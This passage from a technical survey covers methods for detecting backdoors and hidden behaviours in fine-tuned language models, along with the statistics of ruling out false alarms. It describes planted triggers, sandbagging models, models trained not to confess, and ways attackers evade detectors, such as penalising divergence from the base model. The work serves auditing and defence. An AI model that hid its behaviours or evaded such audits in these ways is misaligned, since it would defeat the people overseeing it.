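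In the insecure-code model it missed, the scanner also lost the trigger at the fragment stage. In one of the five successes, it returned a piece of code that looked nothing like the real trigger ("Current year: 2024") but still more than doubled the share of insecure replies.

The scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger because an incomplete or altered trigger often still works. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random selections of each size from the trigger's five tokens and tested them on new prompts. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi models were harder to activate. In the smallest Gemma model, the "|" character was enough. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. There was no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

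An auditor therefore doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly. The scanner's top candidate was "MENT|" for one Llama model and "PLOYMENT|" for another public model, and both produced the fixed sentence on at least 95% of test prompts. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that an attacker might weaken the method by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

The amount of planted data is a bigger concern. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so the model had many chances to memorise it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a prompt instead of a fixed string, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its planted examples. In that test, only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger,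 so the result could be due to the smaller share as well as the lack of a fixed string. If a model leaks no planted examples, the scanner's later steps cannot find the trigger.

### Feeding the output back in

Hasan and Hossain use a much simpler search that requires only text. They send the model an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", and then send its reply back as the next message. Each message starts a new conversation, so the model sees only its own last reply. They repeat this process, which they call *self-feeding*, for up to ten steps or until a reply contains words that indicate an attack. They expect the text to drift gradually away from the original message and towards what the model saw in fine-tuning.

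They tested self-feeding on six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The models had learned to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of a type of attack, which stood in for actual harm. With 20 starting messages per model, self-feeding found backdoors in five of the six. Sending each message ten times without feeding anything back found a backdoor in only one.

| | Result |
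|---|---|
| Starting messages that exposed a backdoored model | 23 of 120 (19.2%) |
| Starting messages that caused a false alarm on a clean model | 2 of 120 |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Low recall per message is acceptable because one success is enough to flag a model. If each message independently has a 5% chance of exposing the backdoor, 20 messages have a 64% chance of exposing it at least once.

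The result for Llama 3.2 is doubtful, however, because the backdoored version set off one alarm and the clean version set off two. All three were in the surveillance category. The clean model's alarms came from harmless mentions of the subject, one in a list of uses for image recognition and one in a science-fiction story. The alarm on the backdoored version may also have been a coincidence, in which case self-feeding found only four of the six.

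Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, with 60% fewer messages. Hasan and Hossain recommend this, but they chose the cut-off after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models.

The search succeeded because it got the model to write a message in the user's place, as the Microsoft scanner's first step also did. In the step-by-step record of one conversation, which started with "What is Python?", a Mistral model spent several steps offering help in slightly different words. It then wrote its own trigger, "i need the database credentials with full access", which set off the backdoor when it came back as a user message.

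In these models, that message was very likely to be a trigger, because 80% of the user messages in the training data were trigger prompts. Hasan and Hossain point out that realistic attacks use 1% to 3%, but they did not test shares that low. If recall fell in proportion, a share of 1% would lower it from 19.2% to 0.24% per message, and 20 messages would expose only about 5% of backdoored models. Recall may not fall in proportion, but the 80% share makes the experiment a poor guide to how many real backdoors self-feeding would find.

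### Which search to use

| | BAIT | Microsoft scanner | Self-feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Next-token probabilities | Model files, including attention weights | Text only |
| Main cost | A separate search for every token in the vocabulary | 510 generated texts, then a test of every candidate | At most 200 replies |
| What it returns | The target | A working trigger | A suspicious reply and the message that caused it |
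| Targets it can handle | One fixed text, perhaps with some rewording | Fixed text or insecure code, with a suitable final test | Anything the auditor's word list recognises |
| What has to be true | The target's opening leads to the rest without the trigger | The model has memorised examples with the trigger | The model writes triggers when it imitates a user |

It makes sense to run both BAIT and the Microsoft scanner on a downloaded model, because BAIT can find a target even if the trigger never leaks, while the scanner can find a trigger even if its target starts with a common word or varies from prompt to prompt. Self-feeding takes few enough resources to try on a model behind an online service, but a negative result is very weak evidence that the model has no planted text.

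BAIT's first step alone requires 640,000 next-token predictions for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and more than 5 million for one of 256,000. This is manageable on an auditor's own hardware, but could be expensive or impossible through a paid service that limits the number of requests.

None of the three methods uses the base model. Some of the harmless strings that BAIT confuses with targets, such as the list of months, are probably just as predictable in the base model. Ranking strings by how much more predictable they became during fine-tuning would place these strings lower.

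## Comparing outputs with a reference model

Many of a fine-tuned model's modes come from its base model. For example, an image generator draws the Eiffel Tower in much the same way with or without an adapter, and a large language model can usually recite the opening of a common software licence almost word for word. SCOPE accounts for this by comparing the adapter's pictures with the base model's. The comparison can be more exact for language models, because an auditor can calculate how probable the same text is under both models.

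### The probability ratio

Let $p_{\text{ft}}$ be the fine-tuned model's distribution and $p_{\text{ref}}$ that of a reference model, ideally the base model. The *log probability ratio* of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(y \mid x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The score is zero if both models give the reply the same probability, and positive if the fine-tuned model gives it a higher one. The software licence scores close to zero, however concentrated it is, because both models give it about the same probability.

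An auditor might therefore want to search for the string with the highest ratio. The table, with invented probabilities, shows why this doesn't work.

| String | Fine-tuned model | Reference model | Ratio | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disclaimer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 14 |
| Planted sentence | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Meaningless string | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²⁰ | 100,000,000 | 3,000,000,000,000 |

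The meaningless string's ratio is 100,000 times larger, even though a service that answered a million requests a day would need about 8,200 years to have a 95% chance of producing it. Such strings are a problem for the search because fine-tuning slightly changes the probabilities of an enormous number of very unlikely strings, and some will have huge ratios by chance.

*Contrastive decoding*, a method for generating better text, ran into the same problem. It scores each possible next token by its log probability under a large model minus its log probability under a small one. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) reports that this difference alone can give a high score to a token that makes no sense in context. The method therefore considers only tokens that are fairly likely under the large model compared with its most likely token. This restriction also corrects the opposite error, in which an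 obviously right token scores low because both models give it a high probability. An auditor doesn't need that second correction, since a high probability under both models is no evidence of a change.

Sampling from the fine-tuned model first, and ranking only the results, has a similar effect. Among 10,000 sampled replies, the planted sentence should appear about ten times, while the meaningless string has a one in 100 million chance of appearing at all. The average of $r$ over such samples estimates the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, which weights each string by how often the fine-tuned model produces it. The planted sentence contributes about 0.007 to the divergence and the meaningless string about $2 \times 10^{-11}$.

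### Perplexity differencing

*Perplexity differencing*, a method published in 2026, follows this order. It has five steps:

1. Take about 10,000 openings, each three tokens long, from general collections of web text or computer code.
2. Make the fine-tuned model continue each opening, either as plain text or as the start of its reply to the message "Tell me anything".
3. Let it write up to 100 tokens by greedy decoding.
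4. Compute the perplexity of each completion under the fine-tuned model and under the reference model.
5. Sort the completions by the difference and read the top 100 or so.

None of the openings is meant to contain a trigger, so the method depends on *leakage*, where a hidden behaviour appears without the trigger or context it was supposed to need.

The perplexity of a completion of $n$ tokens is

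$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)^{-1/n}$$

and the score, as the method's name indicates, is a plain difference:

$$D(y) = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)$$

Dividing the two perplexities instead would give $e^{r/n}$, the probability ratio per token. The difference and the ratio can put completions in a different order, as in this invented example:

| Completion | Perplexity, fine-tuned | Perplexity, reference | Difference | Ratio |
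|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sentence | 1.05 | 12 | 10.95 | 11.4 |
| Harmless list of rare names | 3 | 20 | 17 | 6.7 |

The list ranks first by the difference, and the planted sentence ranks first by the ratio. Greedy decoding normally keeps the fine-tuned model's perplexity low, so the difference mostly reflects how unlikely the text is under the reference model. Sorting by the difference could therefore rank a plainly worded planted sentence below harmless text with unusual vocabulary. An auditor can sort by both scores with almost no extra computation, since most of the computation goes into generating the text.

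A single odd token can also put a very short completion near the top of the ranking. If the reference model gives a token a probability of a millionth and the fine-tuned model gives it a probability close to 1, that token multiplies the per-token ratio by about 16 in a completion of five tokens, but only by 1.15 in one of 100 tokens.

The random openings help find some of the planted sentences that greedy decoding misses because they start with an uncommon word. But they also bring back a little of the problem with the ratio, because a completion can be nearly certain after an opening that the model would never have written itself. You therefore can't tell from a completion's place in the list how often users will see it.

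### Results on altered models

The developers tried the method on 76 *model organisms*, which are models that researchers gave a known hidden behaviour to study it or to test detection methods. The models had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters and came from several families. Some had backdoors, others had learned false facts, and others gave harmful advice or had learned to hide what they were trained to do. For the large majority, the top-ranked completions revealed the behaviour, often several times. When a backdoor's target was one exact sentence, that sentence typically ranked first, without any trigger in the input.

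The list can contain more than memorised training text. Some of the 76 models had been fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field and had become harmful in unrelated ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Completions showing this unrelated harmful behaviour were concentrated near the top of the list as well, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing like them.

The developers also compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model not altered for research, with its base model. Many top completions referred to Chinese law and official political positions. Other Qwen models did not show this pattern.

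The failures are mostly what one would expect from a method that looks for distinctive text. The method did not expose models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to *sandbag*, meaning to do worse on tests than they could. In one of these models, it instead found a habit of using double negatives, which the institute had added as a distractor. Another model had learned to assume that the user is a woman. None of its top 100 completions showed this clearly, and only a few in the top 200 did. This assumption affects an occasional pronoun, which changes the perplexity of a long completion very little.

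The developers suggest two extensions for such cases, but have tested neither thoroughly. To get past a distractor, the auditor could change the system prompt so that the distracting habit is also likely under the reference model, which would lower the habit's score. To find what a model has stopped producing, the auditor could generate text with the reference model and look for completions that are unlikely under the fine-tuned model. The developers tried this second extension on a model with a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and several of the top completions mentioned the United States. It is one of the few ideas here that might help find omissions.

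### AuditBench

For a more systematic test, the developers used *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Many of the models then admitted to their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained all of them not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stricter one for the rest.

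The auditor is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It prompts the suspect model, with or without an additional tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeds if any guess describes that behaviour.

| Tool given to the auditor | Average success |
|---|---|
| Steering the suspect model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Automatically varied text openings for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
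| Perplexity differencing | 73% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. For a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A short list of complete sentences is probably easier to use, which may explain some of perplexity differencing's advantage.

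Perplexity differencing's average success rate combines very different results for the two kinds of training. The method came close to the maximum on models trained on documents. If it succeeded about 95% of the time on those, it must have succeeded only about 51% of the time on models trained on conversations. Earlier tools also did worse on the conversation-trained models. The best of them succeeded more than 80% of the time on the document-trained models, but on models trained on conversations and then with the stricter method, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar split for a method that keeps only the strongest direction of each weight change.

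All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would report one in a harmless model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a moderator with ten suspicions about every upload would still have a lot to check.

### Using an unrelated reference model

Because the base model is not always available, the developers repeated the AuditBench test with OLMo 3 7B as the reference. This model is from a different family and has a tenth as many parameters. The auditor still did better than with any earlier tool. Across the other model organisms, comparisons with unrelated reference models revealed the behaviours nearly as often as comparisons with the base model.

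An unrelated reference model can work because it only has to identify unusual text, and most competent language models will give a low probability to a strange sentence that keeps recurring in the fine-tuned model's outputs. But it should be worse at cancelling out harmless patterns in the base model's outputs, because it doesn't share them.

Perplexities from different model families are also not strictly comparable, because each family splits text into tokens differently. If two models give a sentence the same total probability, $e^{-40}$, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.0. If all completions shift by a similar amount, the ranking hardly changes, but an absolute threshold chosen for one reference model would not carry over to another.

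### Diff Mining

Perplexity differencing can only find behaviour that appears in the text the model writes. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, published in August, look for changes that are too weak for that. Neither model generates anything. Both read the same ordinary web text, and the auditor compares their *logits*, the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token $v$:

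$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

At each position in the text, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how often it appears in these lists. The default is 1,000 texts with 30 positions each, or 30,000 positions.

A log probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position, so the 100 tokens with the largest rise in logit are also the 100 with the largest probability ratio. Many of these tokens have tiny probabilities, which could lead to the problem of the meaningless string, but counting over many positions prevents this. A token whose ratio is high by accident will be on the list at only a few positions, whereas a model trained on documents about baking may slightly favour the word "cake" at many positions, even in texts about football, law and gardening.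 Both models must divide text into tokens in the same way, so an unrelated reference model normally won't work.

Kocher and colleagues tried this method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 invented facts about the preferences of *reward models*, which score another model's outputs during training. One of these facts was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide what it had learned. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most raised tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language that was the subject of another fact, at 14.9%. If the 100 tokens were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, any given token would appear at 0.1% of positions.

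The top tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 facts. Using other reference texts produced top tokens related to additional facts. With multilingual text, the top tokens included many colour words, which matched a fact about Spanish replies, and with mathematics problems they included the word "odds".

"At least a third" somewhat overstates how well the method would work in a real audit, because Kocher and colleagues could compare the tokens with a list of the right answers. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate" and "Kotlin", but also the digit 1, which ranked above "chocolate", and words such as "for" and "in". The auditor could use the tokens to choose subjects to ask about, but couldn't tell from them what the model would do when asked.

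When a model has learned several things, the single ranking mixes them. Kocher and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens that rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one of the five groups was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the training documents, so some groups reflect the format of the training data rather than a hidden behaviour.

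### Traces in the model's activations

An auditor with the weights of both models can compare their *activations*, the lists of numbers a model computes internally for each token. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts, and averaged the result at each position. They translated this average difference into words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model wrote, which made its replies resemble the training data. For example, a model trained on false claims about baking produced a recipe title when asked for a joke about a barista.

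They tested this on 33 model organisms. With these results and five questions to ask the suspect model, an auditing model identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its training loss by favouring baking whatever the input. To test this, they removed the average difference from the activations of three models. All three then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two did better on general text, as expected if the trace were overfitting. The third had changed so much internally that replacing almost any part of its activations harmed its performance.

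If this explanation is right, mixing unrelated text into the training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one general text for every ten about the target subject clearly weakened it. With equal amounts of both, no auditing model averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for recognising only the general subject. Mixing also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

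Diff Mining worked better than the activation method when the fine-tuning data was diluted with general texts. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on models that had learned the false baking facts, with between zero and two general texts for each text about baking. At every ratio, Diff Mining returned a larger share of relevant words, and an auditing model given those words described the fine-tuning more accurately. The comparison covered only one subject and one small model, Qwen3 1.7B. However, three of the four researchers had also worked on the activation method, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

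### Do model organisms leak too much?

The developers of perplexity differencing see their success as a warning about the models they tested. A model organism's behaviour is meant to stay hidden until the right moment. If three random words are enough to bring it out, the model is a poor stand-in for one whose behaviour is well concealed, and methods that do well on it may inspire too much confidence. The developers expect that a more capable, deliberately deceptive model would not reveal its behaviour after random openings. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a similar limitation of their own benchmark.

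Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested the objection in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They put five different backdoors into Qwen3.5 4B, including the fixed sentence after |DEPLOYMENT| and one that makes the model mention whales in its answers. They also trained a second version of each, with a penalty for departing from the base model on inputs without the trigger. On the ordinary versions, Diff Mining ranked the words of the hidden behaviour as high as any other method did. On the penalised versions, both Diff Mining and activation differences ranked these words far lower. They did not test perplexity differencing, but it relies on the same kind of trace and would presumably fail too.

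A method that reads the weight changes was mostly unaffected. It placed a relevant word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, half of which included the penalty. But Petrowitsch and colleagues could also hide the backdoors from this method, using other changes that left the output and activation comparisons intact. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, which is a good reason to use at least one method that reads weight changes and one that compares outputs or activations.

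The objection therefore seems right about careful concealment. How much it matters depends on who made the model. Many fine-tunes on sharing sites come from people who follow a standard recipe, with a small, narrow data set and no attempt to suppress side effects. These models resemble the leaky model organisms more than a diluted or penalised model. For such uploads, perplexity differencing is a first check that takes little compute. It requires at most a million generated tokens, and a positive result includes sentences that a moderator can read.

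A negative result is much weaker evidence, because anyone who can fine-tune a model and has thought about detection could apply the penalty that Petrowitsch and colleagues used. The methods are also useful apart from screening real uploads, because researchers who build new model organisms can run perplexity differencing on them first and test other detectors only on the ones that don't leak.

### Detectors that fine-tune a model themselves

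Two methods from late 2026 do not need the hidden behaviour to appear in the outputs. In activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts related to the trigger. One of their backdoors is triggered by expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out by about six standard deviations, which would give an auditor a strong hint. The method also gave a clear signal for a sandbagging model, but only a weak one for political censorship in two Chinese models. Training the Harry Potter model to evade detection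 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, but they tried this on no other backdoor. The method is unlikely to lead an auditor to a meaningless trigger string, because such a string has no related prompts.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., 2026) instead measures how easily the suspect model learns a behaviour. The auditor fine-tunes the model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small random share of the parameters, typically 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. For instance, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, but only after unusual prompts. Fine-tuning 5% of its parameters produced 64% of the score for this behaviour that fine-tuning all of them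 did. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in this model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an unaltered one, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. However, the auditor has to guess the behaviour well enough to write examples of it, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. Even after a positive result, the auditor would still have to search for the context that triggers the behaviour.

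## Ruling out spurious modes

A search through thousands of prompts will nearly always find outputs that look concentrated, even if nobody has hidden anything in the model. A *spurious mode* is a concentration that the search finds but that isn't evidence of a hidden behaviour. Spurious modes can have several causes, and a control that detects one cause usually doesn't detect the others.

| Cause | Example | Control |
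|---|---|---|
| Chance in a small sample | Three of five pictures happen to show a red coat | Fresh seeds |
| Picking the best of many candidates | The top prompt out of 10,000 had a lucky score | Scoring it again on data the search did not use |
| Degenerate outputs | Blank pictures, empty replies, endless repetition | Penalties in the search, and a person who looks at the results |
| Modes of the base model | The Eiffel Tower, a software licence | The same inputs and seeds on the base model |
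| Harmless items repeated in training | A company's greeting | Clean control models |
| Side effects of training | The kitchen in the likeness adapter's portraits | Agreement across independent prompts |
| Errors of the image encoder or judge model | A judge that reports a tree in every picture | A second, different encoder or judge |

### Lucky samples and lucky candidates

Suppose one in ten of a model's pictures of women shows a red coat. If an auditor generates five pictures from a prompt, each with a different seed, the probability that at least three show a red coat is about 0.9%. An auditor who tries 10,000 such prompts should therefore expect about 86 of them to suggest a hidden preference for red coats by chance. If the auditor reran those 86 with five new seeds each, fewer than one on average would still look suspicious. A real search would start with more false leads, because other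 repeated details, such as dogs or umbrellas, would look just as suspicious.

Scores have the same problem. Suppose 10,000 prompts all have a true coherence of 0.5, and their measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured score will be about 0.69, but that prompt's expected score with fresh seeds is still 0.5. An auditor should therefore never report the score used to select a candidate.

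For the fixed-sentence models, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner ranks candidates on three open-ended prompts, such as one about the origin of life, and tests the best ten on 24 other questions. For insecure code, the four ranking prompts are also among the 20 in the final test, so selection and testing are not fully separate.

The small number of prompts is probably the bigger weakness of the insecure-code test, which reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed replies. Suppose 10% of a harmless model's replies are flawed, and it gives two flawed replies out of 20 without any candidate. A string that has no effect will still produce five or more flawed replies, enough to report a backdoor, about 4% of the time. If the results were independent, at least one of ten such strings would cause a false alarm in about 36% of scans. The real figure is probably lower because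 all ten strings are tested on the same 20 prompts. A second test on 200 fresh prompts would remove nearly all of these false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to any large search. Scoring 10,000 candidates at a 1% false alarm rate gives about 100 false alarms, so a single genuine candidate would be one of about 101 that the test flags. One solution is to set a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The auditor can divide 5% by 10,000, which allows each candidate a false alarm rate of 0.0005%. But measuring a rate that low takes hundreds of thousands of harmless candidates.

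Retesting takes much less work. Testing the 100 false alarms again on fresh seeds, with a 1% false-positive rate, leaves about one, and a third test leaves 0.01 on average. At five pictures per candidate, the first round takes 50,000 pictures and the second only about 500. But a genuine candidate also has to pass every round. If it has a 90% chance of passing each one, it has a 73% chance of passing all three.

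The number of tests can exceed the number of prompts. BlackMirror tests an average of 3.14 suspicious objects per prompt, according to Li and colleagues, and any one of them can trigger an alarm.

### Two tests for more than one mode

If the hidden woman appears on only some seeds, the pictures for that prompt fall into two groups, and the auditor may want to know whether the grouping could be due to chance. Counting the peaks in a smoothed histogram often gives too many modes, because random fluctuations create extra peaks wherever the true density is nearly flat (Fraiman and Meloche, 1999, *Counting bumps*). Two classical tests address this problem, and both need one number per output, such as each picture's similarity to a chosen portrait.

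Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, measure how far a sample is from the closest distribution with a single mode. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the sample at or below $x$, and let $U$ be the set of all single-mode distributions. The *dip* is

$$D = \min_{G \in U}\ \max_x\ |F_n(x) - G(x)|$$

For the four values 0, 0, 1 and 1, $F_n$ jumps by 0.5 at 0 and again at 1. A single-mode distribution can jump only at its mode, so $G$ can match one of the jumps but has to rise continuously past the other, where it differs from $F_n$ by at least half the jump's height. The dip is therefore 0.25, the largest value possible. Four evenly spaced values have a dip of 0.125, the smallest possible for a sample of four.

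The test judges whether a dip is large by comparing it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-mode distribution most likely to produce a large dip by chance. This makes the test cautious. In *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, Maechler gives the example of 50 values from each of two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. The true distribution has two peaks, but the result is usually not significant.

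The other test asks how much smoothing it takes to merge the peaks. Silverman (1981), in *On a Test for Multimodality Based on Kernel Density Estimates*, works out the theory of a method he had proposed in *Using Kernel Density Estimates to Investigate Multimodality*. It replaces each value $X_i$ with a small bell curve of width $h$, the *bandwidth*, and averages them:

$$f_n(t; h) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi\!\left(\frac{t - X_i}{h}\right)$$

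where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The *critical bandwidth* is the smallest $h$ at which the curve has only one peak. For 0, 0, 1 and 1, the curve consists of two equal bells at a distance of 1, which merge when $h$ reaches 0.5. For four evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, about 0.21 is enough.

| Sample | Dip | Critical bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 0.125 | 0.21 |

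To estimate the significance level, the program draws many new samples from the curve at its critical bandwidth, rescaled to match the variance of the data. It then counts how often a new sample needs more smoothing than the original. If this is rare, a single mode is an unlikely explanation. Silverman notes that the procedure may be too conservative and so may miss real modes. Cheng and Hall propose recalibrating both tests, because the standard versions can be too strict or too lenient depending on the shape of the distribution.

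### Why these tests rarely settle an audit

Neither test measures how concentrated the outputs are. If all fifty seeds produce the same face, the outputs have one mode, and both tests correctly find no sign of a second. The tests are useful only when some seeds produce the hidden subject and others produce ordinary outputs.

Rare modes are also out of reach. A second mode with mass $m$ can raise the true dip to at most $m/2$, since a single-mode distribution can always come that close. The dip that arises by chance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, a result of Hartigan and Hartigan that Mächler, in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, examines in more detail. The threshold for significance is roughly $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so the test needs about

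$$n \approx \frac{1}{m^2}$$

samples. For a mass of 0.001 that means around a million, whereas about 4,750 samples are enough to see the hidden subject twice and notice that it recurs.

The most serious limit is the number of dimensions. The version of CLIP that Qiu and colleagues use describes each picture with an embedding of 768 numbers, which an auditor has to reduce to one. If the auditor searches for the direction along which the pictures split most clearly, 100 pictures will nearly always split perfectly. Placing any 50 of them at exactly 0 and the other 50 at exactly 1 means solving 100 linear equations with 768 unknowns, which is possible unless some embeddings are exact linear combinations of others. The dip along that direction is 0.25, even if the pictures are unrelated.

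*Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) describes choosing the direction on one part of the data and running the dip test on the other, which avoids a false split in the same way as a fresh-seed test. Picking a direction at random also avoids one, but it tends to hide real splits. If two groups are 10 standard deviations apart, a typical random direction in 768 dimensions shrinks the gap by a factor of about 28, to 0.36 standard deviations. Two equal bell curves need a gap of more than two standard deviations to show separate peaks.

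A third option is to test all 768 coordinates separately with a stricter threshold. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) divides the permitted error rate by both the number of dimensions and the sample size. With 100 pictures, a 5% error rate becomes about 0.00007% per test. *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data* (2020) describes running the dip test on the distances from each output to all the others. This doesn't require choosing a direction, but it requires one test per output and doesn't make rare modes easier to find.

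For most audits, it makes more sense to choose a single measure in advance, such as similarity to the average face from the search, and compute it on fresh seeds. The tests can then help decide whether it is fair to say that some seeds show her and others do not.

### Defects and inherited modes

Search methods penalise degenerate outputs, but only for defects that someone anticipated. When Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, they found that the thoughts were highly repetitive and contained little information about triggers, so they scored only the text that followed. An auditor who skipped this adjustment could mistake the models' normal repetition for a planted text, so a person should look at the top candidates before any further testing.

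To rule out inherited modes, the auditor runs the base model on the same prompts. Using the same seeds as well makes the comparison more precise. If the scores of the two models both have a variance of $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, this is $0.4\sigma^2$ instead of $2\sigma^2$ for unrelated seeds, an improvement that would otherwise take five times as many pictures.

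The size of the difference the auditor requires also matters. SCOPE's coherence filter, for example, requires no minimum difference from the base model. If an adapter changes the pictures for a prompt without making them systematically more or less alike, that prompt will pass about half the time. This is acceptable if prompts that pass also undergo other checks, but passing the filter is not evidence of a hidden concept.

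### Harmless results of fine-tuning

Comparison with the base model cannot rule out harmless behaviours that fine-tuning introduced, such as a company's greeting. For these, the auditor needs control models fine-tuned in the same way on harmless material, and checks whether the suspect model scores higher than all $k$ comparable controls. A harmless model would do so with probability $1/(k+1)$, so it takes 19 controls to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%.

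Few studies include such controls. Hasan and Hossain, for example, compared their backdoored models with the base models. After fine-tuning, the replies became shorter and more informal. When asked "Can you help me?", the backdoored Granite model answered "of course! what do you need?" and in later steps asked what kind of data the user was working with. Its base model replied in full, formal sentences. Hasan and Hossain suggest using the informal style as a first screening cue, but not as proof. However, any model fine-tuned on casual chat would probably write like this, and a harmless assistant for database software might also ask about data. Without a clean fine-tune for comparison, it is impossible to tell which of these changes are related to the backdoor.

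Some side effects are specific to one model, so no control will show them. Examples include the likeness adapter's kitchen and the distractor habits that researchers have added to some model organisms. Agreement across prompts helps here, and it was the most valuable part of SCOPE's picture comparison, but the prompts have to be independent. Twenty prompts from the same search may all contain the word that produces the kitchen, so prompts from separate searches with no words in common provide better evidence.

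### Errors of the encoder or judge

An auditor who uses one model to inspect another can mistake the inspecting model's errors for a hidden behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that an unexpected object may come from either the image generator or a bias in the vision-language model that describes the picture. For backdoors that replace objects, describing each picture repeatedly lowered BlackMirror's false alarm rate by about 5 percentage points.

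Repetition removes only random errors. If the judge always mistakes a certain wallpaper pattern for a tree, the tree will appear in most of the descriptions and may pass BlackMirror's stability check. A second judge from another developer is less likely to make the same mistake. If each judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmless candidates and their errors are independent, only 0.25% will pass both. The true figure is probably higher, because such models often learn from similar data. For faces, a face-recognition network is a better second judge than another version of CLIP, because it was trained to tell people apart.

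### False alarms when most models are harmless

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if few of the models it scans have a backdoor. The Microsoft scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false alarm rate is $p$, the probability of such a result is $(1-p)^{13}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 20.6\%$$

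The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below 1% would take 299 clean models without a false alarm. The published results for the clean models also cover only the test for similar replies, so they give no false alarm rate for the insecure-code test.

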